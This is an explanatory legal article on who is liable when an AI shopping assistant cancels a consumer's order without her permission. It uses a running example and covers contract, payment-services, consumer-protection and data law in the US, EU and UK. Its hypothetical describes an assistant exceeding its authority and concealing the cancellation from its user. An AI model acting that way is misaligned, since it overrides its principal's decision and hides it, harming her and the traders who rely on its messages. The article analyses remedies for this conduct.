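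### Whether the shop can rely on the cancellation

The shop's position depends partly on whether it had accepted Ana's order. Many online shops say in their terms that a confirmation email only acknowledges the order, and that they accept it when they dispatch the goods. Until then, Ana has only made an offer, which she can withdraw. After acceptance, an American buyer has no general right to cancel, though the shop can agree to release her. The US Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule covers sales in people's homes and at temporary venues such as fairs, not online orders.

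Either way, the cancellation has legal effect only if it counts as Ana's. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets people make contracts through an "electronic agent" even if nobody reviewed what the program did. Under the act's official commentary, the program is a tool and its user is responsible for the results. The shop received the cancellation through Ana's account and may have since sold the costume to someone else. It would argue that she made the assistant look authorised by connecting it, which is a good argument unless the shop had reason to doubt the message.

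A retailer that runs the assistant itself has a weaker case, because it knows what its own software did and why. A Singapore cryptocurrency dispute gives some idea of how a court might see it. In 2017 a fault on the exchange Quoine led it to fill a customer's orders at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the reversal broke the contract, under which filled orders were irreversible. Software had placed the orders, so the judges looked at what its programmer had known. A shop's terms usually leave it more room to cancel than Quoine's did, at least before dispatch.

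### Whether an assistant can use a consumer's right to withdraw

Under the EU's *Consumer Rights Directive (CRD)*, someone who buys goods online can withdraw from the contract without giving a reason, from the time of purchase until 14 days after delivery. The UK has kept the same right in regulations from 2013, but American buyers lack it. To withdraw, the consumer only has to send the shop a clear statement. Since June 2026, EU shops that sell through a website or app have also had to offer an online withdrawal function, which an assistant could use as easily as Ana could.

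The right to withdraw belongs to the consumer, and the directive has no rule on whether software may use it for her. If Ana asked her assistant to withdraw, there would be little to object to. If she didn't ask, she could argue that the statement was not hers, that the contract still stands and that the shop still owes her a costume. But the shop has to refund her within 14 days of a valid withdrawal and can't easily tell whether she authorised the one it received. National contract law would have to decide who bears the risk.

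The shop must acknowledge a withdrawal made through the online function and include the date and time. This should alert Ana, unless the assistant gave its own inbox as the contact address. *AI shopping agents*, an analysis of UK law by the law firm CMS, says that if software makes a purchase as the consumer's personal agent, giving the required information to the software might be enough. If the same reading applied to cancellations, a shop could meet its duties without Ana learning anything. CMS calls the UK answers "uncertain and untested" and notes that the existing rules assume a human reviews and places the order.

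The right also has exceptions. If the shop was sewing the costume to her child's measurements, neither Ana nor her assistant could withdraw, and the shop could insist on delivering it.

### Payments that should have gone through

Payment law mainly protects people against money leaving their accounts without permission. In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits a customer's loss when a thief uses her debit card, often to $50 if she reports it quickly. EU banks generally have to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. These rules may not cover every unwanted purchase by an assistant, because the US act normally excludes transfers by someone the customer gave access to, until she tells the bank to stop them. They don't cover Ana's cancelled costume, because the money stays in her account or returns to it.

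The same act also covers payments that fail. The U.S. Code's *Liability of financial institutions* makes a bank liable for "all damages proximately caused" when it fails to make a transfer that the customer properly instructed. The bank is not liable if the account was short of money, a court had frozen the funds or the transfer would have exceeded a credit limit. Nor is it liable for events beyond its control if it took reasonable care, or for a technical fault that the customer already knew about. If it made an honest mistake despite sensible precautions, it owes only the actual damages the customer can prove.

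Suppose Ana's bank wrongly declines her $30 debit card payment for her child's costume, and she has to drive to a shop that charges $38. She could claim the extra $8 and the petrol. But if the assistant cancels the order after the payment, the bank has followed her instruction, and if the assistant never submits the payment, the bank has no instruction to follow. She can claim nothing under the section in either case, although her child is still left without the costume she ordered.

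It is unclear how the section applies to banks that block payments by AI agents, as several US banks had begun to do by October 2026. A customer would have to show that she had "properly instructed" the order her assistant submitted, and the terms of her account might mean that she had not.

*Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), usually called PSD2, is the main EU law on blocked and refused payments. Article 68 lets a customer and a payment provider agree on spending limits. The provider can also reserve the right to block a card for security reasons, suspected fraud or a greatly increased risk that the customer can't repay credit. It must tell the customer about the block and the reasons for it beforehand if possible, and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless this would compromise security or break another law.

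Under Article 79 of PSD2, a provider that refuses a single payment must notify the customer, give its reasons if possible and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal. A good notice from Ana's assistant would contain nearly the same information. The provider must send the notice at the earliest opportunity, and normally by the end of the next business day. If it refused Ana's payment at 10 a.m. on Wednesday and took the full time, she would hear on Thursday evening, a day after the deadline for Friday delivery.

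The same article forbids a bank to refuse an authorised payment that meets all the conditions in the customer's contract. But a refused payment order counts as never received, so the directive's rules on compensation for failed payments don't apply. Ana would have to rely on contract law to claim her $8.

### What the new EU payment rules would change

Articles 68 and 79 remain in force, but the EU has nearly finished replacing them with a Payment Services Regulation. According to Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on October 29, 2026 by 27 votes to none. The European Parliament still had to hold its second reading, but the chair of its economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unchanged. According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*,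 the rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, so they are unlikely to apply before autumn 2028. They won't bind the UK, which has its own version of PSD2.

The agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026) contains the closest thing to a law about Ana's budget. Payment providers would have to offer every customer a spending limit, for a single transaction or a period of time, and couldn't change it on their own. They would have to refuse any payment that would take the customer over the limit, and tell her why and how to change the limit. Of Ana's four cases, only the one where she set the limit and is told about the refusal would be lawful for a bank.

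The text also includes a mild form of precommitment. If a customer raises her limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours unless she has already chosen a different delay or opted out. Suppose Ana learns of the refusal at 10 a.m. on Wednesday and raises her limit at once. She can pay from 2 p.m., before the 6 p.m. deadline. If she doesn't see the message until 3 p.m., the increase takes effect at 7 p.m. at the earliest, an hour too late. Opting out then wouldn't help, because the same delay applies to the opt-out.

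Limits that a bank infers would get much less support. A provider would have to suspend a payment if it had objective reasons to suspect fraud, but an unusual payment would not be enough by itself. A bank therefore couldn't hold Ana's costume order as suspected fraud just because she rarely spends that much in a month. For most suspensions it would have to explain the risk to her and try to reach her before deciding. If it then refused the payment, it would have to give specific reasons and, where applicable, a way to correct the decision.

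These duties apply to payment providers, and a company doesn't become one just because its software makes purchases. A few assistants might qualify, such as those that send payment orders from a customer's account at another bank, because they may be offering a payment initiation service, which EU law regulates. Article 79 of PSD2 requires such a service to notify the user if it refuses to initiate a payment. The new text would let it refuse for "objectively justified reasons" and forbid it to change the amount or the payee. In the US, a wallet company that issues a card and agrees to make transfers can count as a financial institution. But even a regulated company isn't refusing a payment when its software cancels an order with a shop, so Ana has to look to consumer law.

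### Hidden cancellations as unfair practices

Consumer law is broader than payment law because it covers misleading silence by almost any business that deals with consumers. In the US, the FTC can act against a business as deceptive if its statements or omissions are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important to their choices. A company that lets Ana believe the costume is coming seems to meet that test. The FTC can also treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Thirty dollars is not substantial alone, but the FTC can count a small harm to many people as substantial, and Ana couldn't avoid a cancellation she didn't know about. The company would reply that its assistant saves most users money, so the case might depend on how many of its cancellations were mistakes.

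The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses from hiding information that the average consumer needs to make an informed "transactional decision", if hiding it is likely to change that decision. Transactional decisions include decisions not to act. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a case about a discounted laptop that was not available in the shop, the EU's Court of Justice held that they also include a decision to enter a shop. Ana's decision on Thursday to walk past the costume shop fits this definition. The court has not applied the rule to a cancellation by an assistant.

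In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans similar practices. CMS considers the Act's definition of a commercial practice broad enough to cover the acts and omissions of companies that design and operate shopping assistants. Its examples all concern purchases, such as an assistant that promotes a product without disclosing that the seller paid for the promotion. The same reasoning should apply to an assistant that hides a cancellation, particularly if the company behind it profits when the user buys elsewhere.

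EU data protection law may give Ana a further argument, though it is also untested for shopping assistants. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal effects for them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on their explicit consent. Official guidelines list cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect. If the assistant inferred Ana's limit from her purchases, the company would struggle to show that she had explicitly consented to cancellations, and she could ask the company to explain the logic behind the decision.

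### What regulators have told businesses about AI agents

The most direct guidance comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, whose *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) makes a business responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. So a retailer whose agent cancelled Ana's order couldn't blame the model's developer. A Canadian tribunal ruled similarly in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a British Columbia passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information.

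The CMA wants businesses to train their agents to respect cancellation rights, to obtain any consent the law requires, and to avoid misleading customers through what the agents "do and do not say". It also wants someone to check the agents' decisions regularly and fix problems quickly. Most examples in its guidance involve a business dealing with its own customers, such as an agent that handles refund requests. But one covers an agent that a company offers as a service for finding the cheapest deals, so the guidance isn't limited to retailers.

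None of the examples is about an agent that cancels an order the customer wanted. The CMA mentions cancellation rights in relation to customers who want to cancel and find it difficult. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* adds that the guidance isn't legally binding but shows what the CMA expects. The act behind it is binding and lets the CMA fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

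In Australia, the government and the regulator have so far treated AI mainly as a new setting for existing rules. MinterEllison's *Contentious AI* reports that the Treasury's October 2025 review found the country's consumer law largely fit for purpose. It also reports that in a late-2025 snapshot, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) flagged risks from the growing use of AI agents, including that technology giants may make it harder for rivals to enter the market or grow when they build AI into their existing services. That would leave Ana with fewer assistants to switch to. Australian law already bans misleading conduct, which can include silence, and lets people who lose money because of it sue for damages.

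The EU may adopt stronger rules. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (February 2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, forecast that the European Commission would propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of the year. The topics under debate include digital contracts, subscriptions and personalisation. Parliament and the Council would still have to approve a proposal before it bound any company.

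### Model rules for digital assistants

The European Law Institute, an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, has written rules specifically for software like Ana's assistant. Its members adopted the rules, which cover every stage of a consumer contract, in April 2025, according to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). The rules separate the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier from her contract with the shop. This matters here because the supplier can break its contract with Ana when its assistant interferes with her contract with the shop.

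Article 6 of the rules, on control, requires the supplier to build in a step where the consumer confirms an action or can object to it, or else to let her opt out entirely. If the article applies to cancellations as it does to purchases, a confirmation step would satisfy even the strict view that the assistant needs permission each time. An objection step would resemble a hold after which the assistant cancels unless Ana steps in. Another provision, on conflicts of interest, would be relevant if a retailer's assistant cancelled her orders from rival shops.

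Under Article 22, an assistant's action might not count as the consumer's if it departs from what she could reasonably expect. Ana could use this rule to argue that her contract with the shop survived the cancellation. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, worried that the rules might be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. For example, if the shop relied on what looked like Ana's cancellation and sold the last costume in her child's size at 4 p.m., Article 22 could leave it owing her a costume it no longer has. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some provisions might be too rigid and hold back innovation.

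UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law body, takes a different approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. A party can't rely on an automated system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. An ordinary shop would usually have no reason to know that a cancellation was unexpected, so it could rely on it, but a retailer that ran the assistant might not be able to.

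Neither set of rules is law unless a legislature enacts it, but companies could adopt the ideas sooner through their contracts. The European Law Institute aims to produce standard terms by March 2027 in a follow-up project, described in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

### What Ana could recover

Ana's most natural claim is against the company that provides the assistant, because it went beyond her permission. In the UK, a company that supplies a service under a contract must use reasonable care and skill. EU rules on digital services can also apply when the user provides personal data instead of paying. Terms that exclude liability may not protect the company, since CMS considers a blanket exclusion unfair and unenforceable against UK consumers. American courts are generally more willing to enforce such terms.

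| Possible defendant | When Ana might have a claim | What she might recover | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Provider of the assistant** | It exceeded her permission or was careless | Financial loss it could have foreseen | How much care courts will expect of an AI assistant |
| **Independent shop** | It had accepted the order and had reason to doubt the cancellation | The extra cost of a similar costume | Whether the assistant's message counts as hers |
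| **Retailer that runs the assistant** | It had accepted the order and had no right to cancel | The extra cost of a similar costume | Whether a household budget authorises the cancellation |
| **Bank** | It wrongly declined the payment | In the US, losses caused by the mistake; in the EU, whatever contract law allows | Whether a payment the assistant submits counts as her instruction |

The amount a user can recover is usually small, and it can be even smaller if she learns of the cancellation late. If Ana hears about it on Wednesday, she can prove a loss of the extra $15 she spends on another costume. If she finds out on Friday morning, too late to replace the costume, the shop refunds her $30 and she has no financial loss, although she would have paid $60 to avoid being without one. Courts rarely award money for disappointment over an ordinary purchase. English courts make an exception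 for contracts meant to provide pleasure, such as holidays, but nobody knows whether they would extend it to a shopping assistant.

Card protections won't help the user either. A chargeback reverses a payment, and the shop has already refunded this one. The UK's Section 75, which makes a credit card company share liability with the seller, applies only to items costing more than £100. Even for purchases, Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert* warns that it is not yet clear whether either protection covers goods bought within an AI platform.

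Few people would sue over $15. Thousands of customers could sue together, but American companies often require each customer to go to arbitration alone. The US Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), which began with a couple's complaint about $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Regulators can act when individual claims are too small to pursue. In the UK, a company that breaks consumer law may have to compensate the customers affected. But the Competition and Markets Authority would first have to find out about the cancellations, and few customers would know to complain.
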